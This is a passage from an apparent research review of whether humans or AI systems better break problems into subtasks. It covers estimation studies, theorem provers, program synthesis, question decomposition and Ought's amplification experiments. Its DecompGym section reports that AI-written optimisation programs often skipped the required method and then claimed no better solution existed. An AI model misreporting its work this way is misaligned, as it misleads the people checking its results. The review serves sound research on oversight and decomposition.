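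An expert splitter therefore has to know when to leave a question whole. MacGregor and Armstrong turned this into a procedure for estimating quantities. People first rate how much they know about the quantity. If they know little and expect a very large number, they run a small trial to compare how widely estimates of the whole and of the parts vary. Splitting is worthwhile only if estimates of the parts vary less. Anyone can learn this procedure, but it requires a trial with 20 people and suits quantities better than arguments.

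Studies of probability judgments also have mixed results. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions more accurately and more consistently when they judged a related event first. In another experiment, untrained forecasters did about as well when they judged a compound event directly as when somebody combined their judgments of its parts. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* warns that a "dogmatic" breakdown, which makes a question conceptually more complicated, can lead to worse conclusions than unaided judgment.

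### When people choose the parts themselves

In most of these experiments, researchers who had thought about the questions beforehand broke them down. *Divide and conquer* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) also tested people without that help. One group estimated quantities directly, a second estimated components the experimenters had chosen, and a third chose their own components and worked out how to combine them. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the second and third groups, so ordinary people were apparently as good at choosing parts as the experimenters.

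But neither kind of breakdown was significantly more accurate than direct estimates. Splitting only replaced a tendency to guess too low with a tendency to guess too high. Because splitting had no clear benefit, the experiment can't show whether people keep the benefit when they have to devise the parts themselves. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, Henrion's participants found the components easier to estimate than the whole, but that feeling was evidently a poor guide to whether splitting would help.

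Training people to split gave more encouraging results. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, gave people wrong answers to estimation questions and asked whether each was too high or too low. After four questions, the participants had a tutorial on breaking such questions into facts they knew or could estimate, and they learned to construct complete and useful breakdowns. This is the most direct evidence that splitting can be taught. The task was also close to Ought's factored evaluation, since the participants were checking somebody else's answer.

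However, the tutorial could not correct factual errors in people's breakdowns, and these errors seriously biased the results. This would be less of a problem for a human splitter with an AI solver, because she could leave the AI to look up facts such as the population of the United States. Her false beliefs would still affect which questions she asks. For example, if she wrongly believes that a drug is harmless, she will not ask about its side effects.

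### Choosing where to stop on the way

A subgoal is a simple kind of breakdown, with one problem before it and another after it. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, tested which subgoals people choose. They give the example of someone who walks from work to the post office by way of a familiar café, because that route is easier to plan. For a journey from s to g through a stop z, their model adds up the effort of walking and planning:

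cost = steps(s, z) + search(s, z) + steps(z, g) + search(z, g).

Here, search means the time a planning method takes to find the route. A good subgoal is a place that keeps search time low on average over all possible journeys.

The researchers analysed data from 806 people, each of whom explored one of 30 small maps. Each map had eight places joined in an irregular network, and people could see only the connections from their current place, apart from regular glimpses of the full map. Each person made 60 journeys, half of them to a place directly next to the start. They then planned ten harder journeys and named a place they would visit on the way.

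Their choices fitted the cost model better than two earlier theories of how people should divide a task. According to the researchers' regressions, the odds that a typical person chose a place were about five to six times as high (e^1.63 to e^1.78) if it scored one standard deviation better than another on the model's scale. A simpler rule, which favours places that lie on many of the shortest routes, fitted even better, and people may use something like it as a shortcut. Correa and colleagues measured how well choices followed the model, not how many people found the single best subgoal, so the result shows good judgment but not how much people could still improve.

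People found shorter routes with practice. Between the first and second halves of the longer journeys, the average route fell from 136 to 120 per cent of the shortest possible length, and the share of perfect routes rose from 70 to 79 per cent. People may just have learned the map, though, and the researchers can't tell whether they also became better at choosing subgoals, because they asked about subgoals only after all the journeys. The subgoals people named also predicted their earlier routes only slightly better than chance. When there were several shortest routes, 75.3 per cent of the routes people had taken were consistent with the subgoal they later named, compared with 70.5 per cent for random choices.

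These results are better than one would expect if people were generally bad at splitting. But everyone in the experiment could explore the whole problem, which had eight parts, before dividing it, whereas Ought's participants often had to divide something they had not seen in full.

Under the same model, whether a subgoal saves effort depends on how the solver searches. In one of the researchers' simulations, a stop halfway reduced the work of two systematic search methods but increased the work of a random search, because that search would often have reached the destination without passing through the stop. A breakdown that suits a human solver may therefore be a bad one for an AI. A mathematician knows from experience which lemmas another mathematician would find manageable, but she may need to relearn this when she splits problems for a solver with different strengths.

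### Where expertise runs out

The defence that Ought's participants were novices is partly right. Cascade's low overhead and the tutorial on estimation suggest that people can learn to write clearer subtasks, choose pieces of a suitable size, use forms of breakdown that have worked before, and leave some questions whole. Occasional bad breakdowns are also rarer when several people attempt the split and someone merges the results.

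Experience helps much less when the splitter lacks information. She may have a false belief, or the work may reveal a connection between two parts that nobody could have known about beforehand. A supervisor who sees the whole task can deal with some of these cases, but then needs the understanding that splitting was supposed to make unnecessary. Neither practice nor merging fixes omissions that nearly everybody would make.

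None of the tasks in these studies was a hard research problem. Crowds wrote about New York and sorted travel tips, and students estimated the wheat harvest. The people who designed the breakdowns knew what a finished article or taxonomy looks like, and could quickly see when a design had failed. In research, it may take months to discover that an approach won't work, so even a diligent splitter gets far fewer chances to learn from mistakes. The gains from expertise in these studies are therefore probably larger than the same amount of practice would produce on research problems.

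## Direct comparisons of human and AI breakdowns

People can learn to break down some tasks better, but requiring them to do it is a bottleneck only if an AI would do it better or faster. In the ideal test, a person and an AI would each break down the same set of problems. The same solver would then work on both sets of breakdowns, with the same number of attempts and the same computing time, and the same checker would accept or reject the results. The difference in the share of problems solved would measure the capability loss, and the hours people spent would measure the throughput loss.

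The solver should also attempt every problem without a breakdown. Otherwise, a tie between the human and AI breakdowns could mean that both helped or that neither made any difference. If the AI may revise its breakdown after a failure, the person should be allowed to do the same. Large projects in which people divided the work can't replace such a test, because nobody repeats them with a different breakdown.

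### Human and AI drafts of the same proofs

Formal mathematics is the best setting for this test because a proof checker can show definitively whether an attempt succeeded. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) came closest to running it, though with models that are now four years old. The study used miniF2F, a set of 488 problems at high-school competition level. A person or a language model first drafts an informal proof. Another model, Codex, turns the draft into a sketch, a series of formal claims without proofs. An automated prover then tries to prove each claim, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks the result.

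One problem is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The draft starts from the fact that (a − 5/28)² is never negative, multiplies it out, and multiplies by 28 to get 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28. Since 25/28 is less than 1, the result follows. The sketch states each step as a separate claim, and the prover only has to show how each claim leads to the next.

The human drafts were solutions taken from a dataset and a competition website or written by the researchers. The model drafts came from Codex and from three sizes of Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text. The steps after the draft were the same for both, and each method had 100 attempts per problem.

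| Author of the draft | Problems solved (of 488) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Codex writes the sketch directly) | 178 | 36.5% |
| Codex | 185 | 37.9% |
| Minerva, small | 185 | 37.9% |
| Minerva, medium | 199 | 40.8% |
| Minerva, large | 199 | 40.8% |
| People | 200 | 41.0% |

With 200 attempts per problem, the human drafts led to 203 solved problems and the large Minerva model's drafts led to 209. The capability loss is 209/488 − 203/488, or 1.2 percentage points. A lead of six problems could easily be chance, so the human drafts tied with Minerva's. A sign test gives p = 0.03 if Minerva's drafts solved six problems that the human drafts missed and the human drafts solved none that Minerva's missed. If the split was seven to one, p rises to 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05.

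However, Codex sketched the same human proof repeatedly, whereas Minerva supplied 100 different drafts. The human drafts were ahead at every number of attempts up to 100, and Minerva overtook them only after about 130. A single human draft was therefore probably better than a single Minerva draft, and the variety of Minerva's drafts made up for this. That variety is an advantage in practice, because few people would write 100 different proofs of the same theorem, but it doesn't mean that Minerva was as good as people at choosing steps.

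The people who wrote the human proofs also weren't trying to help an automated prover. Jiang and colleagues suspect that such proofs leave gaps that a reader can fill but a prover can't. The system solved a 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, proving that (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) can never be simplified, with a Minerva draft but not with the human one. A person who knew the prover might have written smaller steps. Since Codex wrote the formal claims in every case, the experiment compares human and AI guidance more than human and AI breakdowns.

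The drafts also had little influence. Without them, the system still solved 178 problems instead of 200, so even a large difference between two authors' drafts would have had little effect on the total. The researchers also read 50 Minerva drafts that had led to successful proofs and found that 21 were wrong. In 13 of these cases the system made little use of the draft, and in the other eight Codex corrected the mistakes.

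### Provers that choose their own lemmas

Later work on provers largely dropped the comparison with humans. In *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) used the same three stages with newer models and told the drafting model not to refer to human proofs. Their system solved 80.7 per cent of the 244 miniF2F test problems, compared with 39.3 per cent for the 2022 system using human drafts. But the sketching model, the prover and the proof assistant had also changed, and the default version of the new system made up to 1,024 attempts per problem instead of 100. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from better drafts.

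*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI much more control over the breakdown. A model writes a blueprint, which is a network of definitions and lemmas leading to the theorem. A prover then works on all the lemmas in parallel. For each lemma, it sees only that lemma and the earlier results it may use, so the lemmas are self-contained subtasks in the sense of factored cognition. When the prover fails, it reports whether the lemma seems false or just too hard, and the model rewrites the blueprint.

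With an openly available model, the system solved 242 of the 244 miniF2F test problems. It also solved 508 of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, at an average cost of 44 cents per problem. The first blueprint was good enough for only 200 of the 508, and the other 308 needed up to 16 revisions.

On 292 of the 672 Putnam problems, or 43 per cent, the prover showed that at least one proposed lemma was false. One blueprint included the claim that every non-decreasing function on the whole numbers with f(mn) = f(m)f(n) is a power of n. The prover found a counterexample, the function that is always zero, so the next version added the condition f(1) = 1. The AI is evidently unreliable at breaking down problems, but the checker finds many of its mistakes and correcting them takes little effort. A person could use the same failure reports, but would have to read them and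 rethink the proof up to 16 times for a single problem.

Chung and colleagues also tested whether splitting helped by giving 200 of the Putnam problems to the same model without a blueprint. It solved 13 with 32 attempts at writing the whole proof in one go, and 109 when it could also consult the proof checker and search a library of known results. With the blueprint and eight revisions, it solved 152. A different splitting method, Hilbert, did worse than no splitting on miniF2F. With the same model, it solved 83.6 per cent of the problems in a single run, while the undivided approach solved 97.1 per cent with tools and 32 attempts.

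Nine problems provide clearer evidence that the choice of strategy can decide the outcome. The system had failed to solve each of them in 4 to 12 runs. The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write an ordinary proof for the blueprint to follow. With the same prover and budget, the system solved all nine within a similar number of runs. The guides in these experiments came from AI, but a mathematician's proof might have helped just as much, and the system can also take an official competition solution as its guide.

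*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) also has the AI revise its own plan. The system solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition and proved 10 of 23 theorems from doctoral qualifying exams. The best earlier open-source system had proved eight of the 23. These provers are much better than those of 2022, but none of these results shows how well they would do with a person's lemmas.

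*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) found that hints in ordinary language helped general-purpose models write formal proofs but could make specialised provers worse. Whether a human breakdown works better than an AI's may therefore depend on which model is solving the problem.

### Better subgoals or more attempts

A breakdown can look useful only because each new subgoal gives the solver another try. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt (2025), in *Shedding Light on Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis*, tested this on ExeDec, which writes short programs from examples of what they should do. One of its models proposes the next intermediate result, and another writes a line of code to produce it. They removed the first model and had the second aim directly for the final output, with as many calls as before.

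On tasks that process lists of numbers, the version without subgoals did only slightly worse on average, excluding programs longer than those in the training data. Subgoals clearly helped on those longer programs and on tasks that combined different kinds of operations. Elsewhere, most of the gain came from calling the solver repeatedly.

For example, one task was to turn [42, −48] into [42, 42], which takes a single operation, the running maximum. ExeDec instead proposed [−48, 42] as an intermediate result, which the solver obtained by sorting the list. The solver then took the larger number in each position of the original and sorted lists, which gave [42, 42]. If breakdowns were judged by the number of tasks solved, this one would count as a success, although the solver had to work around a bad subgoal.

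This is a serious problem for comparisons of splitters, including the one between one human draft and 100 drafts by Minerva. But Zenkner and colleagues tested only one splitting system, in one domain, and removing a weak splitter doesn't show what a good one could add.

*ProofCompass* (2025) has some evidence that extra attempts aren't the whole explanation. A language model chose lemmas for a specialised prover, which then solved 51.6 per cent of its test problems in 32 attempts. Without the lemmas, the prover needed 128 attempts to do as well. The lemmas therefore cut the number of attempts by a factor of four, although choosing them also took some computing time. With both the lemmas and 128 attempts, the prover solved 53.3 per cent.

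*Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) kept the solver and the search method fixed and changed only the splitter. It compared a splitter trained to imitate reference subgoals with one that was also trained on how well the solver did. On list tasks, the solver succeeded in 66.5 per cent of cases with the first splitter and 73.6 per cent with the second. With the reference subgoals themselves, it solved 94.7 per cent, so better subgoals could still add 21.1 percentage points.

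The reference breakdowns come from the computer-generated programs behind the tasks, not from people, so whoever has them already knows a correct answer. They show that there is a lot to gain from splitting tasks better, but not whether people would achieve that gain.

The same experiment also suggests that a breakdown should not be judged by its resemblance to a reference. The imitating model matched the reference in 79.2 per cent of steps and the other model in only 31.7 per cent, yet the solver wrote the correct code more often for the other model's steps (87.2 against 73.0 per cent). In one task, the first step was to subtract 2 from every number in [9, 1, 4, 0, 1], which gives [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. The imitating model proposed [7, 0, 2, 3, −1], which agrees in three of the five positions. But none of the available operations could produce this list, because the two 1s in the original would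 have to become different numbers.

### Valid breakdowns of factual questions

In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen2.5-72B break down questions from six question-answering collections. They inspected 120 of the breakdowns and judged 103 valid, or 86 per cent (95 per cent Wilson interval about 78 to 91 per cent). A typical question asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Its breakdown asks first for the founding members, then for their capitals, then for the capital farthest north.

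The inspectors judged whether each breakdown fitted the question and kept its chain of reasoning, but did not compare it with one that a person had written from scratch. A language model also produced the reference breakdowns, some by translating existing annotations, and people then checked them all. The figure of 103 also doesn't measure whether a solver gets more answers right with these breakdowns, or how long a person would have taken to write better ones.

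The main experiment tells us more about what is at stake, because it gave nine models the checked references and measured accuracy. The models had to answer from memory. They either saw the whole breakdown at once or got each subquestion separately, without the original question. Averaging the reported changes over the six collections gives:

| Solver | Change with the whole breakdown | Change with isolated subquestions |
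|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +11.0 points | +12.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.6 points | −3.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.3 points | −3.7 points |

Even a correct breakdown barely helped the two stronger models, and they did worse when the steps were isolated. Neither a human nor an AI could have improved their results much by breaking these questions down. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that such models already do the necessary reasoning on their own. A breakdown also can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know.

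We can estimate how much accuracy Qwen2.5-72B would lose through its own invalid breakdowns if its valid ones are as good as the references. Its average accuracy was 32.1 per cent without a breakdown and 43.1 per cent with a whole checked one. If the 14 per cent of its breakdowns that are invalid merely fail to help, accuracy falls short of the checked version by 0.142 × 11.0, or about 1.6 points. If they always lead to a wrong answer, the shortfall is 0.142 × 43.1, or about 6.1 points. On this rough estimate, breakdowns checked by people give accuracy a few points higher than the model's own when the solver is an older model of medium strength. That advantage comes from checking breakdowns, which takes people less time than writing them.

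### Who designs the workflow

In all the provers above, people designed the workflow, which is the fixed order in which models draft, split, prove and revise. The AI chose the lemmas for each theorem. People therefore did some of the splitting in these systems, but they did not break down the individual theorems.

*Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several human-designed workflows in which the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, both split the problems and solved them. The table gives the model's scores on competition mathematics (MATH), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and multi-step factual questions (HotpotQA).

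| Workflow | MATH | HumanEval | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 17.1 | 83.6 | 60.3 |
| Reasoning step by step in one answer | 50.1 | 86.2 | 63.2 |
| Choosing each step after seeing the last result | 44.7 | 89.9 | 53.3 |
| Planning all steps, then doing them in order | 52.1 | 82.5 | 63.0 |
| Planning all steps, with some in parallel | 48.0 | 84.3 | 65.2 |

The best workflow was different for each kind of task. Choosing one step at a time worked best for programming but lowered the score on factual questions by seven points compared with a direct answer. A person might therefore beat an AI on one collection of problems only because the AI had the wrong workflow for it.

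Liu and colleagues then let a model choose the workflow for each task and switch to a more elaborate one if it had little confidence in the answer. Across their tests, no fixed workflow was both cheaper and more accurate than this automatic choice. So an AI can choose well among workflows designed by humans. Whether it can design better ones is a separate question. A fair test would give engineers and the AI the same models and budget, and count the engineers' design time.

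The same researchers tested all nine combinations of three model sizes as splitter and solver on the mathematics problems. A larger solver raised accuracy much more than a larger splitter. If that is also true of stronger models, who writes the breakdown may matter less than how good the solver is, at least on problems like these.

*DecompGym* (2026) tests whether AI models can implement methods that people have already devised for splitting up large optimisation problems. One of these methods, column generation, starts with a small selection of the possible options and repeatedly solves a side problem to find options worth adding. The 12 models tested succeeded at the first attempt on between 56.8 and 100 per cent of problems, with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol succeeding on all of them. The best current models can therefore implement expert breakdowns very reliably, which is easier than inventing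 them.

An audit also checked whether each program had used the method. Of the 108 attempts that failed this audit, 93 had returned workable solutions within 1 per cent of the best possible. Usually, a column-generation program had looked for the best solution only among the options it had generated, then reported that no better one existed. Checking only the answers would have missed this. Comparisons of human and AI breakdowns need a similar audit, particularly if the solver is strong enough to ignore bad instructions.

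### What it would take to include people

None of these newer studies had people and an AI break down the same problems for the same solver. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) did run a controlled experiment with people, and its results suggest how difficult such a comparison would be. Seven participants each translated six ordinary proofs into the formal language Lean, three with AI tools and three without. The tools raised the chance of a correct result by 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 50. They added an estimated seven minutes per problem, but the interval ran from 44 minutes saved to 57 minutes lost.

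The experiment tested access to tools that are now out of date, and participants worked from a finished proof, so nobody had to find the main steps. Its results are therefore weak evidence about whether people or AI are better at splitting up a proof. In a separate survey, two-thirds of the 27 people who gave a usable answer wanted to keep high-level control of the work when they used AI, so mathematicians might keep choosing the lemmas even if an AI chose better ones.

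A decisive experiment would have to be much larger. Suppose that 10 per cent of problems can be solved only with the AI's breakdown and 5 per cent only with the person's, which is a capability loss of five points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent level, the experiment would need

(1.96 × √0.15 + 0.84 × √(0.15 − 0.05²))² / 0.05² ≈ 470 problems.

If each human breakdown took two hours, like Ann's, the full set would take 940 hours of skilled work. Researchers could avoid most of this by using published solutions as the human breakdowns, as Jiang and colleagues did, and their 488 problems would have been just enough. A modern version could give the same prover one published solution and one AI-written proof for each Putnam problem, and allow it equal attempts with each. But this would again compare an AI that can adapt to the prover with people who wrote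 for human readers, and it would not measure how long people take.

Outcomes in mathematics are also easy to score. To compare a human and an AI breakdown of the choice between two transit systems, researchers would have to wait about ten years for the results or ask a panel to judge the recommendations. The panel might prefer the breakdown most like its own, and resemblance predicted usefulness poorly even for lists of five numbers.

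## How far a few human breakdowns can be learned from or reused

A person who needs two hours to split a problem is a bottleneck only as long as they have to split every problem themselves. They could instead split a sample of problems and let a model learn from it how to split the rest, or write one procedure that suits a thousand similar problems. Researchers have hoped to do both since research on factored cognition began, and they have tried both.

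### A model that imitates the splitter

Iterated amplification needs far more training questions than a person, H, could split, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H′, to imitate H. H answers a sample of questions with the help of the current model, X, and H′ learns from a record of every step to predict H's subquestions and final answers. Meanwhile, H′ takes H's place on many more questions, and X trains on the answers. H has to keep supplying examples throughout training, because X's subanswers change as it improves and H′ must learn how H would respond to them.

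Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy tasks. In one, X receives a shuffle of 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after k repetitions of the shuffle. To follow an item through 20 shuffles, the splitter asks where it is after 10, then asks where an item in that position would be after another 10. If k is odd, the splitter also looks up the result of one more shuffle.

The table lists the number of splitter calls for each task. The hours are calculated separately, assuming a person would take 90 seconds per call, the usual time limit in Ought's Mosaic sessions.

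| Task | Calls to the splitter | Hours at 90 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a chain of definitions | 6,000 | 150 |
| Repeating a shuffle | 7,000 | 175 |
| Adding up the values that match a pattern | 10,000 | 250 |
| Finding the label of a connected group | 20,000 | 500 |
| Finding the distance between two points in a network | 24,000 | 600 |

A model that learned directly from correct answers needed tens of millions of them, while H′ needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples. Even if the first figure is only 10 million, H′ needed 417 to 1,667 times fewer examples. But amplification took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question.

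Six hundred hours is 15 weeks of full-time work, which a company could easily pay for if it cares about the task. But at Ann's two hours per split, the same numbers of examples would take 12,000 to 48,000 hours, or 6 to 24 years at 2,000 hours a year. If she has fewer than 6,000 problems, she will have split them all by hand before the model has enough examples.

But no person spent any of these hours. The splitter was an algorithm hand-coded for each task, so the experiment provides no evidence about people. Unlike an algorithm, which follows the same few rules every time, a person words similar subquestions differently and sometimes chooses bad ones, and H′ would have to learn from that. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples. Their counts are consistent with this, since the two tasks with the most complicated breakdowns needed at least 20,000 calls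 and none of the others needed more than 10,000. They also acknowledge that they have not shown that a model can learn messy real-world breakdowns at all.

They still expect splitting a task to be much easier to learn than solving it, because splitting it is easier than doing it without X's help. That is clearly true of shuffles but less clear for proofs, where finding the right lemma can be most of the work. A model that could reliably imitate Ann's choice of lemmas would have learned a large part of her mathematics.

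### Recording a procedure exactly

Ought tried a more literal kind of automation in Affable, a prototype that cached a person's actions for reuse. Derek Elkins, the programmer who built it, tested it on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. He asked and answered questions that followed the steps of a standard abstract machine for evaluating lambda calculus expressions. After he had worked through two short expressions, the prototype could evaluate all others without him, including ones that compute powers and ones that never finish. He confirmed this by reading the stored actions as program code.

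Two examples were enough because the machine has only a few rules, and those two expressions used all of them. The procedure for shuffles is just as short, with one case for even numbers and one for odd. H′ needed 7,000 examples because it is a neural network trained from scratch and had to infer the procedure, whereas a recording copies it.

A recorded breakdown can be reused only for questions that have the same form as an earlier one. Questions about two cities' transit problems will rarely be worded alike, even if the same breakdown suits both. A person or a program has to recognise the similarity, and language models seemed promising for that.

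### Language models as imitators

In 2019, Ought trained the language model GPT-2 on human breakdowns of estimation questions, such as how many cells are in a frog. The model's predictions matched the human steps 15 per cent of the time. Even this required a rigid format, in which people restated the question as a quantity, listed the quantities needed to calculate it, and gave a formula such as A1 / A2. Another system based on GPT-2 split trivia questions, searched Google for answers to the parts, and got about 30 per cent of the questions right. Ought considered both results weak evidence that the approach might work. The 15 per cent figure may understate the model's usefulness, since a step can differ from the human one and still be useful.

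Ought also estimated how quickly more data would improve a model's predictions. In its tests, as in earlier work on other tasks, halving the prediction error required multiplying the number of examples by a constant, k. If k were 5, someone with 1,000 breakdowns would need 25,000 to cut the error to a quarter. The value of k depends on how people write the breakdowns, and Ought's estimates of it helped Ought decide on the rigid format.

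*Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) had more success with real human splits by making the task much narrower. One of its questions asks which team the most valuable player of a 2015 basketball tournament plays for. An annotator clicks where the question should be cut, and a program turns the pieces into two subquestions, one about who the player is and one about his team. A model then learns where to cut.

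The researchers compared ways of breaking down 50 questions, scoring the final answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. The model's cuts scored 65.4 after training on 200 examples and 69.4 after training on 400. Cuts made by people scored 70.4, and subquestions that people wrote freely scored 70.8. Fifty questions are too few to distinguish these two scores from the model's 69.4, so with 400 examples the model was about as good as the people it imitated. Making 400 examples at 90 seconds each would take ten hours.

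A few examples were enough because the questions were so alike. In a sample, 92 per cent either followed a chain from one fact to the next, combined two conditions, or compared two things. The wording of the questions also already contained the subquestions. The system could not split "What country is the Selun located in?", although the answer takes two steps. The text places this mountain in the canton of St. Gallen and the canton in Switzerland, but the question doesn't mention a canton.

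Imitation was much harder with more varied questions. For *Break It Down: A Question Understanding Benchmark*, Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020) had trained crowd workers write 83,978 breakdowns of questions about databases, images and texts. At 90 seconds each, these would take about 2,100 hours to write. A check found 97.4 per cent of them correct. A model trained on them got only 54 per cent of its breakdowns right, despite having about 210 times as many examples as Min's. In *Complex Reading Comprehension Through Question Decomposition* (2022), reference subquestions raised the scores of two small models by 2.3 and 1.7 points, while subquestions from a trained splitter raised them by 1.1 and 0.7, or 48 and 41 per cent as much.

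All of these models are obsolete, and newer ones need far fewer examples. EleutherAI, a research group, put ten examples of nested arithmetic into a prompt for GPT-3. On the simplest expressions, the model was right 66 per cent of the time when the examples showed each step, and 15 per cent when they showed only the answers. The same approach failed on word problems with five answer options, where GPT-3 scored 21 to 22 per cent and guessing would score 20. EleutherAI notes that the individual steps were harder and no single algorithm solves all such problems.

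People no longer have to write the examples. *DRIFT* (2025), a system that translates theorems into formal language, splits each statement into its logical parts by following five sample breakdowns that Claude Opus 4 wrote and human experts checked.

This leaves little need for H′. A model that learned to split problems during its general training doesn't have to study thousands of Ann's breakdowns, unless her choice of subquestions reflects her values, as it might when the problem is about a transit system.

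### One procedure for a whole kind of problem

EleutherAI's two results differ partly because one procedure works for every arithmetic expression but not for every word problem. People can break down each problem individually, as Ann does when she lists the lemmas for a theorem, or they can write one procedure for each kind of problem and let an AI follow it every time.

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how Ought developed such procedures for its research assistant, Elicit. A developer starts with a simple one, such as finding the most relevant paragraph of a paper and answering from it. She runs it on questions whose answers she knows, looks through the recorded steps to find which one failed, repairs that step or splits it further, and tries again. The final versions did much better on new test questions:

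| Task | Answers tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a medical trial | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Reporting how well participants kept to their treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The last row is the best evidence for reuse. The developers worked out the procedure on medical trials, and it was also the best of those they tried on papers from a different field. They only had to supply new sample answers.

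Some of the improvement came from the sample answers rather than from better splitting. On the language-processing papers, choosing several relevant paragraphs instead of one raised accuracy from 38 to 55 per cent, and adding the sample answers raised it another 14 points, to 69 per cent.

The developers' own way of splitting a task was not always what improved the results, either. To find out whether a trial used a placebo, they had the model follow the steps they had used themselves: list the groups of participants, describe what each received, and ask whether any of it looked like a placebo. They also had it ask the question of every paragraph separately and combine the answers. Accuracy rose from 71 to 98 per cent, almost entirely because of the paragraph-by-paragraph questioning. A plain search for words like "placebo" reached 94 per cent, although it was very poor at describing what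 the placebo was.

This method needs questions with known answers, which are scarce in research. Reppert and colleagues don't report how many hours the repairs took. They expect language models to eventually write the procedures, find the faults and make the repairs.

#### One rule for every book

A reusable breakdown can be so simple that it needs no judgment. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a program at OpenAI that split every book by the same rule. If a text is short enough, a model summarises it. Otherwise the program cuts it into chunks, the model summarises each chunk, and the joined summaries go through the same process until one summary remains. The program cut an average book's original text into about 200 chunks.

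People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing between them, but they never split a book. Working on single tasks in a tree of summarising tasks saved them a lot of time, because reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, over 50 times as long as one task. Since the tasks in a tree were similar, a model trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well on whole books as one trained on all parts.

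Human readers rated the best model's summaries of 40 new books on a 7-point scale. More than 5 per cent of the summaries scored 6, and more than 15 per cent scored 5. On average, the summaries were still much worse than human-written ones. They often read like lists of events, and they changed noticeably when the program cut the book in different places. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only a short extract and summarized it as a marriage proposal.

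Wu and colleagues thought a learned splitter might avoid some of these mistakes, but doubted it could handle a love affair that builds through small hints, each too minor to be included in its chapter's summary. The model they used could read only about 1,500 words at a time, whereas current models can read a whole novel at once. But the researchers split books mainly so that people could supervise the model without reading every book in full, and that reason still holds.

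#### When the solver gets better

*Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) gives more recent evidence on how the value of a fixed breakdown depends on the solver. The task is to edit a three-dimensional scene from typed requests in ordinary language. Gowda split it in advance into finding the objects, choosing the operation, filling in values such as a size, separating requests that contain several edits, and naming unlabelled objects. Ordinary code found the objects, chose the operation and separated multiple edits wherever a request was unambiguous, and the model did the rest.

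The test covered nine models, from one small enough to run on a laptop to Claude Fable 5.1. With the code in place, all nine scored 86 per cent on choosing the operation, and eight scored 91 per cent on finding the objects. Gowda did not break down the task of naming objects, because no fixed rule can do it, and scores on that task still ranged from 67 to 100 per cent across models.

The equal scores are less surprising than they look, since the models were no longer doing that part of the work. The overall scores are more informative:

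| Model | Model does the whole task | Code does its share |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (0.5 billion parameters) | 27% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89% | 90% |

Gowda's breakdown added 58 points for the weakest model and one point for the strongest. It lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score at choosing operations from 100 to 86 per cent, or from 22 correct requests to 19. The test had only 88 requests in one program, nine of them about naming objects, and most of the larger models ran it once. The breakdown also relied on people labelling the objects in the scene beforehand, a job Gowda could not hand over to code.

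Robots show a similar pattern with training data in place of model size. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) splits every task into moving the arm into position and then handling the object. This worked better than learning the whole movement at once, but the advantage was smallest with 50 demonstrations per task, when the robot had the most data for learning the structure on its own. According to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), the Agentless system fixed software bugs better by following three set stages than agents did by making their own plans. However, Agentless dates from 2024, and agents have improved greatly since.

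### What is left to choose for each problem

A simple calculation shows how much human time a reusable procedure can save. Suppose a procedure takes D hours to design and serves N problems, but a share e of them don't fit, and a person has to split each of those by hand in t hours. Then

human splitting time per problem = D/N + e × t.

With invented values of D = 40 hours, N = 1,000, e = 10 per cent and Ann's t = 2 hours, this comes to 2.4 + 12 = 14.4 minutes per problem, compared with 120 minutes if she splits every problem herself. The exceptions take up 12 of those 14.4 minutes, so a procedure that covers more cases would save much more time than one that is quicker to design.

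AI can also take over choosing the procedure. *RA-MoWE* (2026) groups questions by which workflows suit them and generates a reusable workflow for each group. In *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026), an agent writes the breakdown for a kind of task, uses code for the steps with known solutions, and revises the breakdown when it fails.

Some procedures, however, don't settle how to split each problem. The rule for books determines every chunk, so nobody has to think about how to split the next book. The theorem provers' workflow also applies to every theorem, but one of its steps is to list the lemmas, which means working out how to split each theorem. If only people may do that step, e is 100 per cent and the procedure saves Ann nothing.

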